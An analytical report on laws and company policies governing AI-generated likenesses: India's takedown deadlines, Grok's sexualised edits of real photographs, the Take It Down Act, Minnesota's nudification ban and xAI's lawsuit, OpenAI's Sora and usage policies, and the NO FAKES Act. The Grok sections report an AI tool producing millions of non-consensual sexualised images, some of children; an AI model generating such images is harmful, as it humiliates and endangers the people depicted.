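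Appeals, particularly the share that succeed, would be better evidence, but they would still undercount mistakes because people cannot appeal against an order they never hear about, and many will not bother. A reinstatement shows that somebody reconsidered, but not always that the original judgement was wrong. Sharma got his account back while the disputed posts stayed blocked, so his case is evidence against blocking the whole account but does not show whether blocking the posts was wrong.

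The best evidence on over-removal would be a random sample of removed posts, with their captions and the reasons for removal. People independent of the government and the platform would judge whether each post broke the rule and whether it could have misled anyone. A South Korean candidate's clearly labelled AI video of herself would break the 90-day ban if it looked real enough. Removing it would be legally correct, but it would still be over-removal if the ban's purpose is to prevent deception. Outsiders can't draw such a sample while the orders stay secret. Surya and Usmani report that a request for information about notices sent through Sahyog, the Indian government's takedown portal, went unanswered.

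### The case for speed

Both governments argue that a late removal achieves little. Indian officials said 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral, according to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. In a statement covered by IANS' *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), the Indian government presented the shorter deadlines and new detection tools as part of its response to deepfakes. In South Korea, an interior ministry official told Kyunghyang Shinmun that people increasingly cannot recognise AI-made content by eye, and that the ministry would use detection software in the June elections to prevent "distortion of voter decision-making".

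The fake Haifa video supports the case for short deadlines, because by the time Meta's policy teams saw it, they thought it was too late to add a label. Speed also matters a great deal for intimate images, which India requires platforms to remove within two hours, compared with 48 under the US Take It Down Act. A forged notice giving the wrong polling date is urgent too, and a moderator can check it in minutes.

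Neither reason applies to Sharma's jokes. The government's complaint that they were in bad taste did not become more urgent with each hour, and deciding whether they threatened public order required context that takes time to gather. One person interviewed by OPB put the chance of getting help from a court within three hours at "0.00%".

The Delhi High Court's order in Sharma's case suggests a compromise that lets officials block a post quickly but requires somebody else to review the decision soon after. That would work only if the user knew about the block and the review had a deadline as strict as the platform's. During an election, a three-week block could keep a joke offline until after the vote.

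## Sexualised images: Grok, the Take It Down Act and Minnesota's nudification law

India's two-hour rule covers both intimate images and impersonation, although they do harm in different ways. A forged speech misleads voters only if they believe it, whereas a fake nude picture of a colleague can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows that software made it. A definition based on deception may therefore not cover such images, and labelling them as AI-generated does not undo the harm.

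### Harm without a mistaken belief

In February 2026 three women told a committee of the Minnesota House that a man they trusted had used AI to turn their photographs into pornography. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, had known him for over 20 years. She said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had targeted more than 80 other women. She was afraid to leave her house for weeks, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She said that when she goes out to dinner, she wonders "who knows that I am one of them?" Another woman, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt.

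An "AI-generated" label would not have resolved that question. Viewers would have learned that she had never posed for the pictures, but they would still have seen realistic sexual images of her that she had not agreed to.

Some of the harm depends on people believing the image is real. An employer may reject an applicant over a picture they think is genuine, and a blackmailer has more power over someone whose family would believe it. A label might help a little in those cases. Hurley called the images of her "convincing", and their realism presumably made them worse, but her distress did not depend on anyone mistaking them for photographs.

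The state of Minnesota argues that the harm occurs as soon as a tool creates the image, because the user who requested it has already seen it. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, answers that creating an image and distributing it raise different concerns. If the user never shares the image and the woman depicted never learns of it, she suffers no distress and loses no job, so the state has to rely on the violation of her privacy alone. It is easier to accept the state's practical argument that once the image exists, the user can share it in seconds and the woman may never get every copy removed.

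### Grok's edits of real photographs

On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok. The Independent reported that people used it to undress women and to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted the results on X, so viewers hardly needed a label to know that AI had made them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that has clashed with Musk before, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It used AI to help classify them and counted 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised. That implies a total of about 3 million sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH also identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which would mean about 23,000 in total.

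The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate after reviewing 4.4 million images from nine days. It concluded that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised imagery of women. The figure is lower partly because it covers a shorter period and leaves out men and children.

CCDH's 65% comes from a sample of 20,000, so its sampling error is probably less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images and could be about a fifth too high or too low. Consent is a bigger uncertainty, because CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, and so could not tell whether the people shown had agreed. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves. But even if nine in ten of the sexualised images were harmless, that would leave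 about 300,000 made in less than two weeks.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, Holyrood reported. Levy and Ortutay (2026) report in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* that xAI also promised to block such edits in places where they were illegal. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children that CCDH had found were still publicly accessible on X.

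Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Five children later brought a class action against xAI in California, two families sued it in Arkansas, and a British Labour MP sued over fake sexualised images of her. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now includes xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to Minnesota's court filing. xAI has also sued users it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards.

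### What the Take It Down Act covers

The main US federal law on such images is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". It also requires platforms to remove intimate images when the person shown asks.

The Act defines an "intimate visual depiction" as, roughly, one that shows an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, a woman's or older girl's uncovered nipple, or sexually explicit conduct. A "digital forgery" is such a depiction, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable" from an authentic one.

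The first definition leaves out images that stop short of nudity. If someone uses AI to put a classmate in a bikini, the picture may be realistic, sexual and humiliating, but it shows none of the listed body parts. Transparent clothing is harder to classify, because the body is visible but arguably not "uncovered". Neither estimate of Grok's output shows how many images contained nudity, so it is unclear how many the definition leaves out. Other laws, including those on child sexual abuse material, may apply to some of them.

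The second definition leaves out obvious fakes. A nude picture with a badly matched head can degrade the person it shows, and whoever sends it round an office may not care whether anyone believes it. But it is not a digital forgery if a reasonable person could tell it from a photograph. A large "AI-generated" mark might even help the publisher's defence, since under the Act the picture is judged "as a whole". Requiring a fake to be "indistinguishable" from a real picture would make sense in a law against forged evidence, but in a law against sexual humiliation it leaves the victims of crude fakes unprotected.

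The duty to remove images may be wider than the crime, because it refers to intimate visual depictions without requiring them to be "indistinguishable". On that reading, a platform would have to remove the picture with the mismatched head even though publishing it was not a crime under the Act. A bikini edit would fall outside both the crime and the removal duty.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

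The removal duty has applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. After a valid request, they have 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The requester must sign the request, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against platforms that do not comply.

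The deadline makes false removal requests a concern. A moderator can quickly see whether a picture contains nudity, but not whether the person in it consented to its publication. The Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, while a platform that wrongly leaves one up risks enforcement. The Act sets no special penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting a request. Someone could file a false request against an adult performer's consensual work or an explicit political satire.

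As in India, platforms have more incentive to remove a post than to leave it up. This is easier to justify for intimate images than for jokes about a prime minister, because two more days online can do a victim lasting damage, while most lawful posts can be restored later with little lost. But the Act does not require platforms to review doubtful removals.

The duty also begins only when a victim finds the image and reports it. Minnesota's lawyers argue that some images circulate in places that even the police struggle to reach, and cite testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute, and at that rate individual requests could deal with only a small share.

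### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota tried to prevent the images from being created. Its legislature passed HF 1606 by 197 votes to 1, and the law took effect on 1 August 2026. The law, which is separate from the state's election deepfake law, applies to companies, not to the users who request the images. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let users "nudify" an image or do it for them.

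Under the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a picture counts as nudification only if it shows an "intimate part" that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show, and is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the part belongs to that person. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) lists the intimate parts as the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

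Because the list includes the inner thigh, the law covers many realistic bikini edits. The table compares how the two laws would probably treat some typical images.

| Image | Take It Down Act | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic fake nude, published without consent | Covered | Covered |
| The same picture, which its maker never shares | Not covered | Covered |
| A clothed woman realistically edited into a bikini | Not covered | Usually covered |
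| An obviously fake nude | Not a digital forgery, though the removal duty may apply | Not covered |
| A realistic fake nude that the person shown requested | Not covered | Covered |
| A realistic satirical picture of a shirtless politician | Not covered | Disputed |

Minnesota's law is much broader than the federal one, but it also leaves out obvious fakes. That is odd if the harm occurs as soon as the picture exists, whether or not anyone believes it. The viewer test probably has a different purpose here, which is to exclude caricature, such as a newspaper cartoon of a naked president, that the law would otherwise cover. But the test also excludes crude pictures meant to degrade someone.

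### Satire, swimwear and consent

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Its complaint included satirical pictures of President Trump in scant clothing and of Musk himself, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk’s company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026). Another of its examples turned J.B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, and Chris Christie, who once governed New Jersey, into sumo wrestlers, TechSpot reported. The law has no exception for satire. It also lacks the federal law's exception for matters of public concern, All Rise News notes.

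The state replied that the law "fully exempts parody and satire", because nobody would believe that the body in a parody was real. But a viewer can know that Pritzker has never wrestled and still assume that the chest is his. The federal judges in California and Hawaii had also found that realistic satire could meet a reasonable-viewer test. It is also unclear whether a man's chest counts as a "breast", and the state suggested leaving doubts about the list to Minnesota's highest court.

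The state's argument could also create a loophole. The state cited the case in which Christopher Kohls's parody labels kept his videos outside the election deepfake law. If labels count under HF 1606 too, an app could stamp "AI-generated" on every nude picture it makes and argue that no reasonable person would believe the body was real. A court could prevent this by considering only how realistic the picture itself looks, but realistic satire that is clearly labelled would then lose its protection too.

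xAI objected that the law covers body parts people routinely show in public when they wear swimwear. The state answered that a competitive swimmer can pose in swimming trunks and share the photograph, because he chose to appear that way. The law applies when software alters a picture of a fully dressed person to put him in the same trunks. This is a good answer for a private individual, and it explains the law's broad list of body parts better than a concern with nudity would, because the injury is that somebody else decided how much of his body to show. It is less persuasive for a politician shown in a sumo belt, since satire routinely shows people in ways they would not choose.

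If choice is what matters, though, it is hard to see why the law has no exception for consent. The state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, but an actor might agree to a digitally generated body because she does not want to undress in front of a camera. The state's better argument is that a tool cannot easily verify consent, and that legislators had heard that the vast majority of these images are not consensual.

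HF 1606 exempts tools that require a user's "technical skill", meaning substantial human skill and judgement in controlling the output. The state said satirists could therefore use Photoshop to make an image of a shirtless strongman, which it thought people could more easily identify as fake. A skilled edit may be more convincing than an automatic one, and it harms the person shown just as much. The exemption makes more sense as a way to limit how many of these images are made, because far fewer people can produce a realistic nude by hand than by typing a request. But Photoshop's generative tools require little skill, so the exemption might cover only some of the program's functions.

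### Liability without knowledge

A company can break the law without knowing what a user has made, even if it forbids nudification and has tried to block it. xAI complained that the law has no safe harbour for good-faith efforts. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. xAI calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 nudified images would owe $50 billion. A court could impose much less, but a company deciding how strictly to filter requests has to take the maximum seriously. Victims can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, as well as punitive damages.

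Texas chose a narrower rule. Levy and Ortutay report that website and app owners there are liable if they knew the person had not consented, or if they fail to remove the image promptly after learning of it. This protects a careful company when a determined user gets around its safeguards. But it gives companies a reason not to look closely at what their tools produce, and it does nothing about images that nobody reports.

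Both xAI and the state cite the company's enforcement figures. xAI says that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests. The company presents this as proof that it polices Grok, and the state presents it as proof that policing users has not stopped the images. The figures can't settle the dispute because they count only what xAI caught and leave out the images its filters let through. The number of images let through would be central under a law requiring reasonable precautions, but it is irrelevant to liability under HF 1606, because one image is enough.

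### The free speech dispute

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a compelling interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes without consent. It argues that HF 1606 restricts speech because of its content, that strict scrutiny therefore applies, and that the state could rely on narrower laws such as the Take It Down Act. Minnesota answers that those laws were already in force while Grok's users were making the images. It compares them to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

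The state also argues that it regulates a feature of a tool, not speech, and that a more lenient test should apply. Jess Hanson, who sponsored the bill in the Minnesota House, told MPR News that there is "no constitutional protection for providing a tool like that". But the same editing tool is lawful or unlawful depending on what the finished picture shows, which looks a lot like regulating content.

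Minnesota has a stronger point about the scope of xAI's challenge. xAI wants the whole law struck down, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state says the company has given a few examples involving sumo wrestlers and strongmen but no evidence of how often people make such pictures. It also argues that xAI cannot speak for users who want to make nudified images, because xAI's rules forbid those images.

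The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and FIRE, a free speech group, also worried about the law's reach, All Rise News reports. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department told the court that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law.

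### A separate Grok for Minnesota

xAI did not wait for a ruling before changing its product. It told the court that it had disabled Grok's nudification capability for users in Minnesota and added restrictions specific to the state, reports Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota rose by more than 10%.

That rise could mean Grok was refusing more abusive requests, more harmless ones or both. xAI had warned that the law would affect satire and restored family photographs, but the percentage does not show whether it did. The changes also helped the state's case in one respect, by showing that xAI could switch the capability off in one place without disabling the rest of the image editor. They also raise the question of why xAI had not switched it off everywhere, since its rules already banned nudifying real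 people anywhere.

### The rulings so far

On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect the next day (*Order*, 2026). xAI had asked for emergency relief nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, and Frank thought the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. A similar delay had counted against Mary Franson in her challenge to the election deepfake law.

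On 4 September Frank also refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He held that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* quotes him as calling the constitutional issues "complex". xAI appealed the same day, and on 9 September Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

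The Eighth Circuit granted that request on 2 October. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as on hold, although xAI's original motion asked for protection only for itself. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have been concerned about free speech, the size of the penalties or something else, so the pause is poor evidence of how they will rule.

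In November, Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before any state can hold an AI company liable. If the court requires knowledge, Minnesota could still adopt a rule like Texas's, which would make a company liable for a picture only if it ignored a complaint or knew the person shown had not consented.

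## What AI companies let users make of real people: Sora and the usage policies

Minnesota's nudification law makes no exception for people who consent. OpenAI, by contrast, made consent the main rule for Sora, an app it launched on 30 September 2025 for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. OpenAI intended living people to decide whether and how users could simulate them, but any user could simulate historical figures.

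### Martin Luther King at the lectern

Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. One clip showed him making monkey noises at a lectern, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Sora rules after offensive Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes surfaced*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) reports that another showed him swearing during his most famous speech, and that someone posted it beneath OpenAI's statement on the subject. His daughter Bernice King complained that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, according to Fortune (2025).

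By 17 October OpenAI had blocked new videos of King at his estate's request. In a joint statement with the estate, the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said the people shown and their relatives should have the final say over their portrayal. Estates and authorised representatives could now ask OpenAI to keep a dead person out of "cameos", Sora's name for videos using a real person's likeness. Engadget, in *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, took the wording to imply that the block was temporary, though OpenAI set no end date.

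Other families made similar complaints about vulgar, unflattering or incriminating scenes, KUOW's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* reports. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, called videos of her father "disgusting". The rule for living people had not worked as intended either. Hollywood studios and actors' unions worried that Sora was generating performers without their consent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open AI to crack down on deepfakes after backlash in Hollywood* (2025). *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that on 20 October OpenAI announced further safeguards and agreed to respond "expeditiously" to complaints.

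The joint statement left much undefined. King died in 1968, so estates' power to object was evidently not limited to recent deaths, but OpenAI did not give a cut-off after which a person counted as a historical figure, or explain who could object if heirs disagreed or there was no estate. An opt-out works best for families who have lawyers and hear about the videos in time. The relatives of an obscure murder victim might have a stronger claim to be left alone than a film star's estate, but they would be less likely to know where to send an objection.

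The block also covered every video of King, so a teacher could no longer make one of him reading his letters aloud, and nobody could make the clip with the monkey noises. A narrower rule against disrespect would have allowed the teacher's video, but OpenAI would then have had to decide which portrayals were disrespectful.

Hardly anyone watching those clips on Sora could have thought they were real, since the app existed to share AI-generated videos. The clips instead harmed King's memory and his family. The incriminating scenes are different because a convincing video of a dead politician taking a bribe could mislead people once shared outside the app. OpenAI's new rule let the family decide in both cases.

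The rule was short-lived because OpenAI shut Sora down. AP (2026) reports that the company announced the app's closure on 24 March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes the decision to the cost of an unprofitable product when computing power was in heavy demand, and adds that OpenAI also decided against video generation in ChatGPT. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date when outside developers would lose access.

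### The wording of the usage policies

OpenAI's general rules on real people have outlasted Sora and have changed since the app launched. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), dated 22 July 2025, told users of ChatGPT and an earlier version of Sora not to edit pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent". It prohibited creating pictures for certain purposes, including impersonation, harassment and intimidation. Read literally, these rules required a user to get a senator's permission before adding a sombrero to his photograph. The user could generate a new picture of him in a sombrero without permission, even one that looked identical to the edited photograph, unless the aim was to harass or impersonate him.

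On 29 October 2025, nine days after the new Sora safeguards, OpenAI replaced its separate policies with a single set for all its products. The current version, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026. It forbids using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". Its changelog mentions training other models, children, high-stakes decisions and national security, but no change to the rule on likeness.

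That phrase sets two conditions, and a use has to meet both to break the rule. The second is met if the content "could" cause confusion, whatever the user intended. OpenAI does not specify who has to be confused. A parody that would confuse only a hurried stranger might therefore be allowed if the company has in mind a reasonable person, as many US states do, but forbidden if it has in mind the most easily misled part of the audience, as the European Commission does.

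Other clauses apply even if the person shown has agreed. OpenAI prohibits deceit, fraud and impersonation. It also prohibits "political campaigning", whether or not anyone is misled. Under the current policy, the Republican committee that made the Schumer advertisement could not have used OpenAI's tools for it, even with an accurate quotation and a large label. Separate bans on harassment, defamation and non-consensual intimate content protect the person shown even when viewers know the picture is fake.

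OpenAI's policy has no exception for satire, art, education or news. The company can grant exceptions to some partners for beneficial uses, but the example it gives is national security and law enforcement, and a cartoonist is unlikely to have such an agreement. She has to rely on the wording of the prohibitions, or appeal if OpenAI penalises her by mistake.

The image company Midjourney puts more weight on what the user is trying to do. ConductAtlas, a site that collects companies' terms, quotes Midjourney's rules as forbidding images made "to attempt to or to actually deceive or defraud anyone". ConductAtlas does not always quote exactly, so Midjourney's wording may differ slightly. As quoted, the rule forbids an attempt to deceive even if it fools nobody. It is less clear whether an honest joke breaks the rule when somebody believes it, because "to actually deceive" can describe either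 the user's purpose or the result.

Midjourney also forbids images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election", according to the same site. That could cover a crude cartoon by someone who wants a candidate to lose. Laws in Minnesota and South Korea have similar requirements about influencing elections, but they apply only to realistic fakes.

| Rule | Date | Main test for real people | Exception for satire or art |
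|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, image and video guidance | July 2025 | Consent for edits; purpose for new pictures | None in these clauses |
| OpenAI, Sora | October 2025 | Consent of the living; objection by an estate for the dead | None announced; OpenAI acknowledged free speech interests |
| OpenAI, usage policies | November 2026 | No consent, and possible confusion | None |
| Midjourney, as ConductAtlas quotes it | Undated | An attempt to deceive, or actual deception | None in the wording quoted |

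A written policy is also weak evidence of what a product will make. xAI's rules already banned nudifying real people while Grok was producing millions of sexualised images, and performers appeared on Sora although OpenAI had promised them a choice. A company has to turn its policy into filters, and OpenAI's phrase about confusion is hard to filter for because a filter has to act before anyone has captioned or seen the picture. Consent is easier to check, but only if the product records who has agreed to what.

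### Protecting the viewer or the person shown

Rules on deception protect viewers who might take the content for real, while rules on consent protect the person shown, who may object even to a replica that fools nobody. Most of the election laws and labelling duties in earlier sections are mainly about deception, but Sora's rule was about consent. The two kinds of rule treat a lot of ordinary content differently.

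| Content | Rule against deception | Rule requiring consent |
|---|---|---|
| A forged confession by a candidate | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An obviously comic video of a senator who never agreed to it | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A new song in a clone of a living singer's voice, clearly labelled | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An avatar of a chief executive, made with his permission, that staff take for a recording | Forbidden, or needs a label | Allowed |
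| A realistic fake flood in an empty street | Forbidden, or needs a label | Not covered |

Political satire is the main argument against relying on consent. President Trump's sombrero video of Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries was easy to recognise as fake, but neither man would have agreed to it. If a politician has to opt in before anyone can simulate him, he can approve the flattering videos and refuse the rest. Judge Mendez objected to California's election law partly because it treated flattering and unflattering videos differently. A consent rule can have the same result without mentioning flattery, because the person shown chooses what to allow. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from adopting such a rule, but the rule restricts political humour much as a law would for anyone who depends on that company's tools.

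The case for requiring consent is stronger for private individuals. A teacher whose pupils put her in a humiliating video has no public record for them to criticise, and an "AI-generated" caption will do little to reduce her humiliation. Performers have a further reason to object, because a labelled clone of a singer's voice can still take work away from her even if every listener knows the voice isn't hers.

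Both kinds of rule have problems when the person depicted is dead. Nobody can ask King what he would have accepted, so a consent rule leaves the decision to his heirs, whose interests may differ from his and from the public's. His estate could license his voice for an advertisement and refuse it to a film critical of his politics. A rule against deception would not give heirs that power, but it would have allowed the Sora videos of King making monkey noises, as long as viewers knew the videos were AI-generated.

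A rule that forbids anything that lacks consent or might deceive protects both groups but blocks every joke in the table. OpenAI's current likeness clause applies only when consent is missing and confusion is possible, so it leaves satirists the most room and people like Bernice King the least protection. The clip of her father at the lectern probably wouldn't break that clause, because "their consent" doesn't settle who decides for the dead and few people would mistake the clip for archive footage. In that respect, OpenAI's written policy in late 2026 is narrower than the promise it made to King's estate a year earlier.

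Requiring both a lack of consent and a risk of confusion works well for the forged arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. She had not agreed to it and it could plainly confuse people, so a company applying OpenAI's wording would not need to decide whether the White House had meant it as a meme.

### The NO FAKES Act

Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn want to turn the consent rule into federal law. Their bill is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance, which they could license but not sell during their lifetime.

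The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a particular person. It covers works in which the person did not actually perform or appear, and real performances or appearances whose fundamental character somebody has "materially altered". Authorised remixing and remastering do not count. A crude caricature falls outside the definition because it is not realistic enough. The definition does not depend on whether viewers are fooled, so a replica can be unlawful even if everybody who sees it knows what it is.

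The bill also expressly rules out the defence that the defendant disclosed the use of AI or said that the replica was unauthorised. Many state election laws do the opposite and exempt labelled content. The bill's rule follows from its purpose, because a label informs viewers without giving the person shown any control.

The exclusions bring back much of what the definition takes in. They cover:

- bona fide news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant;
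- documentary, historical and biographical portrayals, even if partly fictional;
- bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest";
- fleeting or negligible uses;
- relevant advertising for any of these.

None of them applies to a replica used to depict sexually explicit conduct.

Only the documentary exclusion has a condition about deception. A film-maker loses it if the replica gives the false impression that the work is an authentic one in which the person took part. The satire exclusion has no such condition, so on its face it protects a deadpan parody that fools half its audience, as well as a realistic replica used for honest criticism. The committee behind the Schumer advertisement could make a decent case under this exclusion. A court might use the words "bona fide" or "public interest" to deny protection to deceptive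 jokes, but it would then have to decide which jokes serve the public interest, and the bill contains no test for that.

A satirist might still be able to use a parody label as evidence that her work is satire, although the label would not excuse her if the court decided otherwise. The bill bars using a disclaimer as a defence, but it forbids treating one as evidence only in a separate provision on accidental lookalikes.

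The bill is more precise about the dead than OpenAI was. The right lasts ten years after death. Heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they show that they have made authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. Recordings or films still on sale count as such use. King's estate would have to register soon after the law took effect and show recent use, and its control would end no later than 2038.

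The bill holds a company liable for a product only if the product is primarily designed or marketed to replicate specific people without permission, or has little other commercial use. The maker of an ordinary video generator would usually not be liable. But users also shared videos on Sora, so if the bill had been law in 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to take down an unauthorised King video after a valid notice, though not to stop users from generating another. The usage policies would remain the main restriction on what users can generate.

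### Would notices silence satire?

Under the NO FAKES Act, a website for user uploads that receives a valid notice would have to remove the replica as soon as feasible, along with any later uploads whose digital fingerprint matches it. Two writers at the digital rights group EFF criticized the bill in June 2026. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, called it another layer of internet censorship that failed to target the real privacy harms. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, argued that it would make lawful speech, including satire, easier to suppress. EFF also signed a letter asking the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill in its existing form.

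Supporters can answer that the bill excludes satire and that its latest version lets people contest a removal. Manatt calls this counter-notice the most significant change. Open-internet groups had criticised earlier drafts for lacking one. Anyone who sends a removal notice must also state a good-faith belief that none of the exclusions applies. A sender who knowingly misrepresents this, or never considers it in good faith, owes at least $25,000. The Take It Down Act gives people who post images no counter-notice procedure and sets no penalty for bad-faith notices.

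These safeguards work better against malice than against honest disagreement. A governor who sincerely thinks a parody is too realistic to be satire has considered the question and owes nothing, even if a court later disagrees. The Montana complaints about Dan Bartel's mailers suggest that people shown in a picture might often take this view.

The counter-notice is also much harder to send than the notice. The complainant can sign electronically, but the satirist has to sign on paper before a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why her work qualifies, and agree that a federal court can hear a case against her. The platform then sends a copy, with her contact details, to the person she mocked. It must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, and it doesn't have to restore it. A satirical video removed two weeks before an election would probably stay offline until the vote.

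Anonymity gives little protection to a satirist who doesn't respond to a notice. The complainant who sent it can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the satirist, and the clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order. No judge has to consider first whether the video is satire. Nanda raised a similar objection to India's rules, under which platforms may reveal a creator's identity to the victim.

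The bill's liability rules add to the pressure on platforms to remove videos. A platform that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica pays only the actual damages if a court finds otherwise. Read literally, this limit does not cover a platform that knew the video was a realistic replica but reasonably took it for satire. If a court disagreed, the platform would owe at least $25,000 for the work, and up to $750,000 if it had not made a good-faith effort to follow the removal procedure. Most platforms would remove a stranger's satirical video rather than take that risk.

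An individual who loses owes at least $5,000 for each work, plus the other side's legal fees. If she wins, she recovers her own fees only if the case was not brought in good faith. These incentives make EFF's prediction plausible, even though the bill's text protects satire. No platform has yet had to apply the bill, so the prediction is untested.

### A bill that one senator stopped

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. S&P Global (2026) describes its backers as a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. Senator Blackburn said in her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass" to exploit people's voices and likenesses. The singer with the cloned voice is a better argument for this bill than scams,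 which a narrower law against deceptive replicas could cover without restricting labelled ones.

On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but lets any one senator object. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he thought the bill might cover the AI pictures that Trump shares and satire from sites such as The Onion. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech. The bill had been through hearings, technical advice and committee revisions, and Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

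The satire exclusion addresses part of Cruz's objection, since The Onion would have a strong defence in court. Some of Trump's pictures would qualify more easily than others. But the exclusion doesn't help if the platform removes a picture first and nobody sues. Cruz told Blackburn that he was happy to work with her but objected "at least as of now", so the bill's supporters had to win him over or find time for an ordinary Senate vote.

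## Writing the rule for an AI model

The notices in the NO FAKES Act would apply only after somebody had uploaded a video, but an AI model has to respond to the request before the video exists. Behaviour rules are the instructions a model follows when responding, as distinct from usage policies, which customers have to follow.

### What a model knows and what it can do

When Judge Mendez ruled on the Kamala Harris parody, he knew that people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real. Meta's staff could see that the page behind the Haifa video was posing as a news outlet. A model asked to make either video would have had only the request and any context the user chose to give. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

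A judge rules on one satirist's case, but a model gives roughly the same answer to everyone who sends the same words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending a message and to look for the response that best suits them all. Claude's decisions are therefore "more like policies than individual choices". Most people who ask for a video of a mayor banning dogs are probably joking, but the model has to give the same video, or the same refusal, to the few who are not.

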